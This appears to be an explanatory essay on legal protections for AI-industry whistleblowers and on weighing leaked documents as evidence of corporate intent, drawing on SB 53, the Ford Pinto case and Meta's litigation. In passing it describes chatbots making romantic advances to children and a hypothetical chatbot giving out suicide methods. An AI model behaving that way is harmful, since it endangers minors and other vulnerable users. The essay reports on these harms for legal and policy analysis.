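AIWI and Coventry University have designed a survey that should be more informative. It is anonymous, is open only to staff at six leading AI developers, and includes trivia questions to catch impostors. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* describes plans for another large survey to test whether workplace culture stops engineers from acting on risks they recognize.

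Some companies now publish their whistleblowing policies. OpenAI first did so in October 2024 and has since revised its policy (OpenAI, 2026). It covers concerns about AI safety as well as breaches of the law. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) contains companies' own answers about their policies. Google pointed to its public code of conduct and several internal policies, while Anthropic had a policy it hadn't yet published. A published policy lets outsiders check what a company promises its staff, but not whether managers keep the promise.

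Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *CA SB53* has required large developers of the most advanced models to give certain employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers. The company must update the employee who made the report every month on its response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports with its officers and directors, except those a report accuses of wrongdoing.

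The quarterly rule could greatly help prove deliberate tolerance, because a chief executive who has received a report can't easily claim that nobody told him. But it wouldn't help the contractor, since the law doesn't entitle her to use the channel.

### Contracts that kept people silent

A person with a legal right to report a danger may still have signed a contract that seems to forbid it. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to promise never to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign in 2024.

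OpenAI backed down when the press reported on the agreements. Sam Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. But such a threat can work even if the company never carries it out, because a departing employee can't know whether the company will.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, usually known as the "right to warn" letter. It objected to confidentiality agreements that "block us from voicing our concerns". The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because they cover reports of illegal acts, and many of the risks the signatories feared weren't illegal yet. They wanted companies to give up non-disparagement agreements and set up anonymous channels to their boards and to regulators. They also wanted protection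 for employees who go public after other channels have failed.

A month later, a complaint about OpenAI's agreements with staff became public. It was made to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. It alleged that OpenAI had required staff to get the company's permission before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up the rewards the SEC pays whistleblowers. An SEC rule forbids companies to impede people, including by contract, from reporting possible securities violations to the agency.

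OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its exit process. Five senators wrote to Altman about the matter. AIWI notes that no regulator has publicly disclosed any action on the complaint, so whether the agreements broke the rule is unresolved. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* says that OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy only after this dispute, and questions how much of the policy is public relations.

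SB 53 has since barred developers from using contracts to stop the employees it covers from making protected disclosures. Companies still use ordinary confidentiality agreements, and they have good reasons to, such as keeping contractors from sharing users' private conversations. The hypothetical contractor has probably signed one. If she is legally an employee, the agreement can't lawfully stop her from reporting a suspected violation to the state, but this protection helps her only if she knows about it.

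### Which laws would protect the contractor

| Law | Does it cover her? | Does it cover the romance rule? | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No, only employees who handle the gravest risks | No | Yes |
| California's general whistleblower statute | Yes, if she is legally an employee | If she reasonably believes that the rule breaks a law | Yes |
| EU whistleblower directive | Only if she works in the EU | If she reasonably believes that the rule breaches the AI Act or certain other EU laws | Yes |
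| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes, even as a freelancer | Probably | No |

SB 53 does not cover her report, for two reasons. It protects only an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", and her job is rating answers. The report must also concern either a breach of the state's transparency rules for advanced models or a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property in a single incident. That incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. A chatbot that makes romantic advances to 14-year-olds could hurt many more than 50 of them over a year, but not in one incident of this kind.

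*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group SB 53 protects. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) is also critical but credits the law with protecting internal reports and making companies tell staff about their rights. SB 53 is fairly strong for the people it covers. An employee has to show only that her report contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

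The contractor's best hope in California is the state's older, general statute, Labor Code section 1102.5. The text on FindLaw protects employees who report a suspected breach of any state or federal law to a government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate. SB 53 leaves these rights intact. The Institute for Law & AI's comments, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), pointed out that the state's advisers on AI policy had left the statute out of their draft's overview of existing protections.

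Whether the statute covers her depends on who employs her. If she works for a staffing firm, the AI company generally counts as her employer too, because the statute extends to businesses that use workers supplied by other firms. If she freelances on an online platform, she would first have to establish that she is legally an employee. California presumes this for most kinds of work unless the company proves otherwise, but she might have to go to court to have the presumption applied.

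She also needs reasonable cause to believe that the rule breaks a law, and even an appalling rule may be legal. California's first law on companion chatbots, passed in 2025, required operators to take measures against sexually explicit images and against chatbots telling minors to engage in sexual conduct, but it didn't ban romance as such. She could argue that a company deceives consumers if it publicly forbids romantic conversations while training its chatbot to allow them. That's a decent argument, and she would be protected even if she were wrong about the law, as long as her belief was reasonable. But few contractors would think of it without a lawyer.

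The statute also doesn't protect employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets, and the company might claim that its guidelines are trade secrets. A separate federal law shields people from trade-secret liability if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. It also covers contractors, but it doesn't stop a company from ending their contracts.

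New York would give someone in this job more protection. Its general whistleblower statute covers independent contractors and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. In September 2026 the state's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe practices, anonymously if they wish, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026) reports that, from June 2027, a new unit will enforce additional protections for children who use chatbots.

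The EU's whistleblower directive would cover her if she did the same work in, say, Dublin, because it extends to the self-employed and to people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. The AI Act applies the directive to reports of breaches of the Act, which prohibits AI systems that exploit a person's age to distort their behavior in ways likely to cause significant harm. She would need reasonable grounds to think the romance rule breaches that prohibition or EU consumer law. If the company then punished her, it would have to prove it had another good reason.

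Legal protection for insiders depends on national laws and how companies apply them. *Call on AI Companies* expresses the belief that several AI companies' internal policies violate the directive, but it offers the details only in private, so the claim remains unproven.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) is the bill that best fits an AI insider, but it isn't law. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a breach of federal law, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Someone who lost a job for reporting could get it back with double the lost pay, and no contract could waive these rights or force them into arbitration.

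Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but worry about the words "failure to appropriately respond". An employer could cite almost any response, even a cosmetic one, to argue that the whistleblower has no protection. In the contractor's case, the company might point to a general policy against sexual content and say it had already dealt with the danger, much as Meta did publicly in 2025.

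The bill also defines an employer as someone who pays the worker. If a platform pays the contractor, the bill clearly binds the platform, but less clearly binds the AI company whose rules she reported. Gitau and colleagues describe a similar gap for researchers at outside organizations that test models.

Senators from both parties introduced the bill in May 2025. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one enacted law in August, which was not this bill. In October 2026, the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, was still campaigning for the bill to pass.

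Even a protected report may achieve little. The agency that receives it may lack the staff or legal power to act, and the public may never hear about the report. California's SB 53 exempts employees' reports from the state's public records law. From 2027 the attorney general must publish a yearly summary of them, but only with anonymous, combined information. This protects employees and companies' secrets, but outsiders will learn almost nothing from the summaries about whether a particular company ignored a warning.

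### Going to the press

The contractor would lose most of her protection by calling a journalist. SB 53, California's general statute and the federal bill don't include the press among their protected channels. The EU directive protects public disclosure only in some cases, such as when the authorities didn't act on an earlier report in time, or when she reasonably believes the public faces imminent or manifest danger. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add a similar provision.

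The same gap affects people who talk to private safety organizations. NPR covered the disputed dismissals of three OpenAI researchers, one of whom had been in contact with METR. Because METR is neither a government agency nor part of OpenAI, these American laws might not protect what he told it, even if the company did punish him for speaking about safety.

People go to the press anyway, partly because it can work. Within weeks of a reporter's questions, Meta removed rules that had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. An internal complaint or a report to a regulator might have taken much longer, if it worked at all.

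Most of these sources stay anonymous. AIWI has documented six named cases and 16 anonymous ones at AI and large technology companies, and says that anonymous reports through journalists now far outnumber public disclosures. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), more than two dozen sources described a dangerously widening gap between the power of AI and people's control over it. Anonymity protects a source only if the details she discloses don't identify her. If only four contractors had access to a leaked guideline, for example, the company can start its search with those four.

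### What happens to people who come forward

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first brought it to light. Employees were first in 17% of cases, the media in 13%, auditors in 10% and the SEC in 7%.

In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, the employee stayed anonymous. Of those who were named, 82% alleged that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their responsibilities. Many said they wouldn't come forward again.

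By the study's own percentages, the 82% covers no more than about 20 people. It is based on what they alleged rather than what a court found, though it would be surprising if most of them had made it up. The study also includes only people whose disclosures led to a scandal, so it leaves out anyone whose manager listened and fixed the problem, and anyone who lost their job without anyone noticing.

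Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the legal protection Congress gave employees in 2002 led them to expose more fraud. Rewards seem to have made a difference. In healthcare, where people who expose fraud against the government can often claim a share of what it recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Neither SB 53 nor the federal AI bill offers a reward. If the pattern holds for AI companies, better protection against retaliation might lead fewer people to come forward than its supporters hope, though a dangerous chatbot rule, unlike fraud, often has no victims with measurable losses.

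### How to weigh an insider's account

An insider's account is strongest on what she saw or did herself. The contractor can say with confidence what her guidelines required her to accept, but if she adds that the chief executive wanted the rule, readers have to ask how she knows. The same caution applies to the Meta employee's message of March 2024 about Zuckerberg's decision on parental controls.

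Many sources are better than one only if they learned of the matter separately. If ten employees all heard about a veto from the same manager, their accounts add little to the manager's own. The sources in Mills's report are good evidence that worry is widespread among insiders, but to show that a company tolerated a harm, someone has to describe a particular warning and what happened to it.

A dated copy of the guidelines can settle some of this. If the contractor keeps one, nobody has to rely on her memory, and the company has to say whether the copy is genuine, as Meta did with its standards. Having earlier and later versions too would be even more useful, because a company can fairly object that a single page lacks context. But copying them may breach her contract or expose private information about users, so she should talk to a lawyer first.

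An insider's motive deserves less weight than it usually gets. A dismissed employee with a grievance can be telling the truth, and so can a witness who might collect a reward. In an earlier version of their study, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) found that rewards for exposing fraud against the government helped to uncover it without leading to more frivolous suits. Kokotajlo's willingness to lose nearly $2 million is good evidence that he was sincere, but he could still have been wrong about the danger. The spokespeople who deny these accounts also have motives, and often they didn't witness the events either.

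Gaps in a witness's knowledge are the hardest thing to allow for. The contractor doesn't know whether a filter blocks the replies she approves, or whether anyone senior read the rule. A safety researcher may know that managers rejected her proposal but not that they had chosen another safeguard, or that the company's lawyers had advised against hers. Journalists also hear mostly from people who are still worried, because an employee who raised the same concern and got a convincing answer has little reason to call a reporter.

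## What a damaging document proves about a company's intent

A leaked page or a quoted email records what one person wrote. Because a company has no mind of its own, a court can punish it for the document only if someone connects the writer's state of mind to the company. Documents that look conclusive in a headline often fail at this step. The Ford Pinto memo, the most famous damaging memo in American business, analyzed fires caused by rollovers, not the rear-end collisions the Pinto became known for.

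### Whose state of mind counts

A plaintiff who wants only compensation can fairly easily tie an employee's conduct to the company, because an American company generally has to pay for harm that its employees carelessly cause at work, whatever their rank. Punishing the company is harder, because it usually requires proof that a senior person knew of the danger or approved the conduct.

In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), the California Court of Appeal judged an employee's seniority by whether they had the discretion to make "decisions that will ultimately determine corporate policy", rather than by job title. If titles settled the question, a company could escape punishment by leaving crucial decisions to somebody with a modest one. By the court's test, the head of a chatbot product who decides what it may tell teenagers probably counts as senior, and a contractor who rates its answers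 doesn't.

Sometimes no single employee knows all the relevant facts. A tester might know that a chatbot gives out suicide methods in long conversations, an analyst that thousands of teenagers have long conversations with it, and an engineer that the filter gets weaker after 50 messages. In 1987, in a case about Bank of New England's failure to report a customer's large cash withdrawals, a federal appeals court allowed the jury to treat what several employees separately knew as the bank's own knowledge. A company shouldn't be able to plead ignorance just because each employee knew only some of the facts.

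But pieces of knowledge held by different employees don't add up to a choice by the company. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington threw out a fraud verdict against the contractor Science Applications International, because the jury could have combined innocent pieces of knowledge into a guilty mind that no employee had. In the chatbot example, the company may have been badly negligent in never putting the three facts together, but nobody decided to accept the danger.

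Lawyers often pass quickly over the difference between knowing about alarming results and deliberately concealing them. According to Law360's *Meta Left Users In Dark About Danger, Tenn. AG Tells Jury*, Tennessee's attorney general argued that Meta's employees saw alarming results from its research program, yet the public "warning never came". To prove deliberate concealment, the state needs to show that someone saw the results, could have issued a warning, and decided against it.

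In *Grimshaw*, two Ford engineers knew that a fuel tank was dangerous but had told a colleague they were powerless to change the design. Ford argued that their knowledge didn't count because they weren't managers. The Court of Appeal replied that the engineers had either asked management for a redesign or known its attitude and kept quiet, and that either way people with managerial authority had made the decision. If the engineers kept quiet, that conclusion is hard to justify without other evidence of what the managers knew, but there was plenty of such evidence in Ford's case.

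The *Model Penal Code* treats a strong suspicion as knowledge, but in 2011 the US Supreme Court required more for willful blindness. Under its test, a person is willfully blind if they believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The case was a patent dispute over deep fryers, in which a manufacturer had copied a rival's fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying.

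Failing to ask isn't enough to prove willful blindness, because an executive who never thought of a survey may have been careless. An executive who suspects that 12-year-olds are using a romantic chatbot and cancels a survey so that nobody can prove it is willfully blind. Cayce Savage alleges that Meta avoided research on young children in virtual reality, which would fit that description if she could show who stopped the research and why.

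### California's test for punishing a company

Many AI companies have their headquarters in California. Under the state's punitive damages statute, as published on FindLaw, a plaintiff must prove "oppression, fraud, or malice" by clear and convincing evidence, which means that it must be highly probable, not just more likely than not. Malice can be an intent to injure, or "despicable conduct" carried on with a "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's rights or safety.

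In 1979, the California Supreme Court applied the standard of conscious disregard to a drunk driver, even though such a driver may hope not to hit anybody. But conscious disregard alone is no longer enough for punitive damages. Justia's *CACI No. 3946. Punitive Damages*, a model jury instruction with notes, quotes a 1994 ruling that the conduct must also be despicable.

Suppose a lawsuit uncovers this invented message from a product manager: "Under-16s are still getting the romantic replies. The filter would cut sessions by 3%, so leave it off." Even with a message this damaging, the plaintiffs would still have several things to prove.

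Plaintiffs need to show that the manager sets policy for the product. If she only runs the release calendar, they need evidence that someone senior authorized her decision or approved it afterwards. The statute also covers a company whose senior people knew that an employee was unfit and kept her on with a conscious disregard for others' safety. Justia's *CACI No. 3947. Punitive Damages* requires jurors to apply the higher standard of proof to questions of rank and approval too, so a strong suspicion that the boss knew isn't enough.

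The word "still" in the product manager's message shows that she knew the replies were continuing, but not that she expected them to hurt anyone. Ford raised a similar problem in *Grimshaw*, where the trial judge had told the jury to look for conscious disregard of the "possible" results. Ford objected that this would condemn almost every design decision, since engineers can nearly always imagine a safer one. The Court of Appeal agreed that the right word was "probable", but thought the error had made no difference. The product manager's lawyers would make the same objection, and the best answer would be a report she had been sent before she wrote the message, describing what such replies do to 15-year-olds.

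Her reason matters as well. Most jurors would probably find it despicable to leave a working filter off to avoid losing 3% of sessions. But if most of those sessions were from teenagers asking how to deal with an abusive boyfriend, and the filter blocked them, the figure could represent the harm the filter would do. We can't tell from the message which she meant.

The statute's definition of fraud includes concealing an important fact to deprive someone of a legal right or otherwise cause injury. If the company was publicly promising that its chatbot never flirted with children when the manager wrote the message, the plaintiffs could use both the promise and the message, but they would still have to prove that somebody meant to deceive.

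### What the Pinto memo was

The Ford Pinto was a small, cheap car that went on sale in 1970. In 1977 the magazine *Mother Jones* published "Pinto Madness", which accused Ford of knowing that the car could catch fire when hit from behind, and of calculating that paying victims would be cheaper than fixing the car.

The evidence was a Ford memo that compared the costs and benefits of a safety improvement. The improvement would cost $11 per vehicle on 12.5 million vehicles, or about $137 million. It would prevent 180 deaths and 180 serious burn injuries a year. Together with some burned vehicles, these were valued in the memo at $49.5 million. According to the popular story, Ford compared the two totals and chose not to make the improvement, knowing that people would burn.

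Gary Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, checked the story in a 1991 article, "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case". According to WardsAuto's summary of his findings, the memo concerned American vehicles in general, not Pintos, and fires after rollovers, not rear-end crashes. It didn't mention the cost of lawsuits. Ford had prepared it for federal regulators, to argue against a proposed rule, and had put a price on human life because the regulators did so.

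The calculation in Ford's memo covered 12.5 million vehicles, but Ford built only about 3.2 million Pintos in ten years, so the calculation couldn't have been about the Pinto. Ford also wrote the memo in 1973, after the car in *Grimshaw* had already left the factory in October 1971 and burned in May 1972.

MacCoun was still repeating the legend nine years after Schwartz's article, writing in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* (Stanford Law Review) that Ford had rejected an $11 alteration to each Pinto on the basis of a cost-benefit analysis.

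### What the Grimshaw jury had

The evidence against Ford in *Grimshaw* was much stronger than the memo. Lilly Gray's Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and a Ford Galaxie hit it from behind after braking to between 28 and 37 miles per hour. Gray died of her burns, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe injuries.

Ford's crash tests had punctured the Pinto's tank at 21 miles per hour. Modified prototypes had passed at speeds where the ordinary car failed. According to evidence the Court of Appeal accepted, changes costing $15.30 per car would have kept the tank safe when a car of the Galaxie's size hit the Pinto at 34 to 38 miles per hour, which covers most or all of the likely range of speeds in this crash.

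The court's opinion discusses three internal documents about fuel tanks, all older than the car. The last row shows the famous memo for comparison.

| Document | Subject | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| September 1970 report | How Ford should respond to a proposed federal fuel-tank standard | Notes that the Pinto would have the "most difficulty" complying |
| February 1971 cost study | Safer tanks for a different Ford model | Puts a tank above the axle at about $10 and a tank within a tank at about $5 |
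| April 1971 report | Delaying protective tank linings or covers in all Ford cars from 1974 to 1976 | Sets a saving of $20.9 million against a cost of $4 to $8 per car |
| 1973 memo | Rollover fires in all American vehicles | Written after the crash, for a regulator |

The April 1971 report is the strongest of these because a Ford vice president chaired the meeting that considered it, and the meeting took place before Gray's car was built. The report records a known danger, a cheap alternative and a proposal to wait. Harley Copp, the executive who had run the crash tests, testified that the highest level of management went ahead knowing that the tank was vulnerable and that fixes were cheap. His successor admitted that the test results had gone up the chain of command.

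Ford disputed the evidence against it. Copp had lost his job at Ford, which the company attributed to absences and poor work and he attributed to his views on safety. The Court of Appeal had to read the evidence in the way most favorable to the side that had won, so its account isn't a neutral history. The trial judge also excluded accident statistics from Washington State that Ford hoped would show Pintos were no more likely than other cars to cause death or injury by fire. The sample was small and the data unreliable, but the jury never saw that side of the argument.

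Better figures give Ford some support. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), a business ethics article, cites Schwartz's figures of 7.0 fatal accidents involving fire a year per million Pintos, against 7.3 for small cars generally. Another analysis put the Pinto's rate of deaths in rear-end crashes with fire about 22% above that of comparable cars (2.74 against 2.24), although cars like the Volkswagen Beetle, which has no fuel tank in the back, distort the comparison.

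The Pinto was probably an ordinary small car with one unusually bad weakness. Ford could still have consciously disregarded that weakness, since a company can refuse a cheap remedy for a danger it knows about even if its product is average overall. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot company that defends itself by saying its rivals' chatbots are just as bad.

The jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. But the test for punitive damages was easier to meet then than it is now. The Court of Appeal held that Grimshaw didn't need clear and convincing evidence of malice, and the statute at the time didn't mention despicable conduct. The law has since changed on both points, which matters when citing *Grimshaw* against an AI company.

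An Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide in 1980, over a different crash and on a narrower charge. By then Ford's reputation was so poor that the company got the trial moved about fifty miles. The law professor Richard Epstein wrote that a steady release of damaging publicity had inflamed feelings before the trial.

### How jurors react to a cost calculation

The Pinto memo was so damaging partly because it put a price on people's lives. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested whether jurors punish companies simply for making such calculations. He gave almost 500 jury-eligible people an account of a car accident. Each person judged one version, and the versions differed in whether and how the company had analyzed the risk.

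Mock jurors were more likely to award punitive damages when the company had done an analysis. Even a sound analysis, done the way government agencies do it, didn't protect the company. The jurors also imposed larger penalties when the company had placed a higher value on a human life.

The last result is perverse. Suppose a design change would cost $100 million and save eight lives. One company values a life at $1 million, so it counts the benefit as $8 million and rejects the change. Another values a life at $10 million, counts the benefit as $80 million and also rejects it. The second company would pay for many safety changes that the first would refuse, but jurors who use a company's value for a life as the starting point for the penalty will punish the second company more.

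Real juries seem to do something similar. Viscusi describes a case in which a six-year-old died after the rear door of a Chrysler minivan came open in a crash. A better latch would have cost $100,000 for tooling and 50 cents per vehicle. Chrysler thought the existing latch posed no significant risk, but a jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages. Viscusi suggests that jurors mistakenly compare 50 cents with the death of a particular child, when they should compare the cost for every vehicle with all the deaths the change would probably prevent.

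In a second set of experiments, Viscusi (2002) found that the size of the penalty depended on how the company presented its analysis at trial. Mock jurors also failed or refused to follow instructions meant to lead them to economically sensible awards.

These were surveys, with no witnesses, lawyers or jury deliberation. Critics have doubted how much such research proves. Lempert's *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* criticized a related study, by Viscusi and a colleague, which held that jurors judge risks badly because they already know that an accident happened. But deliberation may not improve jurors' decisions, since in other experiments it made punitive awards larger and less predictable.

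The mock jurors had some grounds for their judgment. A company that has calculated how many people a design will kill can't claim it didn't know, and knowledge is part of what a plaintiff must prove. But the calculation doesn't also prove that the choice was wrong.

What the company counted is a better guide to its intent. If it weighed the cost of a safeguard against deaths and injuries, it gave the victims some weight, though whether it gave them enough is debatable. The Pinto memo contained this kind of calculation. In the legend, Ford made a much worse one, in which the victims mattered only because they might sue. Meta's November 2024 document on scam ads, as Reuters described it, resembles the legend more than the memo, because it compared revenue from the ads with the likely cost of regulatory settlements.

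Viscusi's findings give AI companies another reason not to estimate how much harm their policies will fail to prevent. If a company had estimated how many attackers its threshold for calling the police would miss, a plaintiff's lawyer could read the estimate to a jury after a shooting, and it would sound monstrous.

### Why a few terrible emails are weak evidence

Discovery covers a great deal of material. Atkins (2026), in *Meta To Face Sanctions Bid Over Addiction MDL Privilege Log*, reports that the documents Meta handed over in the federal litigation over social media addiction included more than 73,841 that it produced late, after withholding them as legally privileged. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Discovery Analysis Litigating Platform Design Discussion Draft* (2025), Meta agreed that its searches would generally go back to 2015, and the court let discovery about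 TikTok go back to January 2016, about a year before the app's launch.

There are good reasons to search records going back to a product's predecessors. The plaintiffs argued that the differences between TikTok and the apps it grew out of bear on what the company knew and intended, and on whether other designs were feasible. But after the search, a lawyer picks the worst few dozen lines for the filing.

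In an invented example, two companies each have a million emails. The careful company has 10 damning ones, perhaps because somebody made a cruel joke or lost their temper, and the company that tolerates harm has 50. A selection of a few damning emails could come from either, so it can reveal little about whether a company tolerates harm.

| | Careful company | Tolerant company |
|---|---|---|
| Damning emails expected in the full million | 10 | 50 |
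| Chance of at least five in the full million | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Damning emails expected in a random 100,000 | 1 | 5 |
| Chance of at least five in a random 100,000 | 0.004 | 0.56 |

If the lawyers search all million emails and quote five damning ones, readers learn almost nothing, because the lawyers could have found five at either company. A reader who initially thought the two companies equally likely should now be about 51% confident that this is the tolerant one. If an independent expert instead draws 100,000 emails at random and finds at least five damning ones, that result is about 150 times as likely at the tolerant company, and the same reader should be about 99% confident.

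The emails may be identical in both cases, but somebody found them in different ways, and a filing rarely explains how. A full count would also help, since 50 damning emails in a million would point strongly to the tolerant company. But plaintiffs have no reason to count the harmless ones.

In practice, damning emails come in clusters, because a single argument can produce ten of them in an afternoon. Even a random sample would therefore be less decisive than the table suggests.

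The company can also influence what plaintiffs can find. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*, the four documents about the advice Meta's lawyers gave its researchers dated from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta was already facing litigation over teenagers' mental health. If staff follow advice to leave out findings, plaintiffs will be picking the most damaging documents from a set that already lacks some of the worst material.

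### Why a record of the decision is different

The objection about selection applies when someone uses a few emails to show what a company is generally like, but mostly not when a document records the decision in dispute. If the minutes of a meeting show that a chief executive heard about a danger, considered a filter and rejected it, thoughtful emails his colleagues wrote that year don't change what he decided.

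Ford's April 1971 report has some of this strength. Even if the plaintiffs had searched all of Ford's files to find it, that wouldn't matter, because the report went to a meeting of the people responsible and concerned the protection that Gray's car lacked.

Selection can still mislead by removing context. The next page of the minutes might record that the chief executive chose a better filter, or he might have changed his mind a week later. The US federal rules of evidence partly address this problem. When one side introduces part of a document, the other can insist on adding any other part that in fairness belongs with it. Newspaper readers have no such right, but a company that complains about missing context can often publish it.

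A genuine record of one bad decision also proves only that the company made that decision. A large company makes thousands of choices about safety, and some will be indefensible even if most are good. The record may justify punishing the company for the harm that decision caused, but it doesn't show that the company's other products came from the same attitude.

### The dispute over Meta's chatbot records

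The public nearly didn't get to see how Meta made decisions about its companion chatbots. New Mexico sued Meta in 2023 over its social media feeds and its alleged failure to protect children from predators. According to Briefly's *Meta balked at turning over AI chatbot records in lawsuit*, the state complained in two motions in autumn 2025 that Meta was refusing to hand over all of its internal chatbot records. The state also wanted testimony from the former researcher Jason Sattizahn, but Meta wouldn't consent to the subpoena.

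The state wanted the records because the chatbots reportedly had sexualized conversations with children and teenagers, and it wanted Sattizahn because he had accused Meta's lawyers of restricting research. Together, the two might show what Meta's managers knew and why they didn't know more.

Meta replied that neither was relevant to the case. In a filing on October 10, which Axios quotes, it also called the request "entirely infeasible" because there were two months left to gather evidence and four until the trial. The state won the argument over the chatbot records at a hearing on November 7, though it wasn't yet clear which ones Meta would have to produce.

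Meta's objections were reasonable on their face. The case wasn't originally about chatbots, and almost any company would resist a large new search so close to a trial, so Meta's refusal is poor evidence that it had something to hide. But the state also had a good argument, because a company's decisions about a new product for teenagers can show whether it still treats warnings about children the same way.

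The state's filing with the emails about romantic chatbots became public less than three months after the hearing. The state had sought evidence on the subject where Meta's conduct already looked worst, so the emails can't show how Meta usually treats its safety staff. They are much better evidence about the particular decisions they describe.

An outsider would learn most from the full file on each decision, including the original proposal, the objections, the reply and the final rule. Neither side had much reason to offer it, because Meta wanted to keep chatbots out of the case and the state needed only enough evidence to persuade a jury.

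### How to read a damaging document

It's best to ask the following questions in this order, because a bad answer to an early one can make the later ones pointless.

1. **Is it authentic?** Check whether the company has confirmed the document, as Meta did with its content standards, and whether the full text is available. A genuine sentence can still mislead if somebody has cut the one after it.

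2. **What was its status?** An approved rule is much stronger evidence than a draft, a forecast or a joke between colleagues. Look at the date, the subject and the intended readers too. The Pinto memo was perfectly authentic, but it fails here as evidence about Gray's car.

3. **How did the author know?** A tester who writes that a filter failed is reporting her own work. An employee who writes that the chief executive wanted the filter off may be repeating a rumor from another department.

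4. **Did someone with authority decide?** Look for evidence that the warning reached a person who could act on it, such as a reply, an attendance list or a signature. A copied email address is weak evidence, since executives don't read everything they receive. If the trail stops with junior staff, the document may prove negligence but probably not deliberate tolerance.

5. **What alternative did that person reject, and why?** The best documents name a specific safeguard, its cost and the reason for refusing it. A refusal because the safeguard would hurt other users is very different from a refusal because it would reduce usage. If no reason appears, the company's explanation deserves a hearing, but one written at the time is worth more than one from a spokesperson two years later.

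6. **What did the company do afterwards?** A later fix is good evidence that the safeguard was workable, but weak evidence that leaving it out had been malicious, because careful companies fix things too. Federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use later repairs to prove fault, partly so that companies aren't afraid to make them. It looks much worse if the company learned that people were getting hurt, still had the safeguard available, and again decided not to use it.

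## What courts, regulators and the companies have done

In 2026, courts ordered Meta to pay New Mexico a total of nearly $26 billion, according to *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026). *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (News From The States, 2026) reports that the company also agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and some territories. Nearly all of this money is for how Meta ran Facebook and Instagram and what it told people about them. The evidence about its chatbots has so far led only to part of one court order.

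These are the main outcomes over social media:

| Case | Finding about Meta's state of mind | Sum | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico child safety, jury (March) | Willfully misled the public | $375 million | Meta said it would appeal |
| New Mexico child safety, judge (August) | Knowingly created a public nuisance | $567 million | Meta said it would appeal |
| Los Angeles, jury (March) | Negligent, with grounds for punitive damages | $6 million, shared with YouTube | Both companies said they would appeal |
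| 47 states, settlement (August) | None | Up to $17.1 billion | Ended a trial in its second week |
| New Mexico privacy, jury and judge (September and October) | Lied willfully 26 times | $25 billion | Meta said it would appeal |

### New Mexico's child safety case

In 2023, investigators in New Mexico created a social media profile for an invented 13-year-old, and adults began soliciting her almost immediately, according to *Meta's threat to quit New Mexico* (Gioino, 2026). The state sued Meta that December, claiming that the company had misled the public about safety and designed its platforms in ways that addicted children and exposed them to predators.

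A jury decided the claim that Meta had misled the public. Jurors were instructed to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who used the platforms because they had not been properly informed of the alleged risks, or who would have stayed away if they had known. They counted 75,000 and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each. For comparison, Meta's internal data, cited by the New Mexico First Judicial District Court, showed about 195,000 monthly Instagram users aged 13 to 17 in the state in March 2024.

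The internal evidence against Meta included a June 2019 document reporting that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. In October 2020 an employee wrote that a feature that suggests people a user may know was responsible for 80% of the rule-breaking connections between adults and minors. ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that a jury found Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about sexual exploitation.

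The verdict is good evidence that people at Meta knew of the risks, but weaker evidence about which safeguards they turned down. A company could willfully mislead people about a danger while working hard to reduce it, so the deception alone doesn't show that it deliberately tolerated harm.

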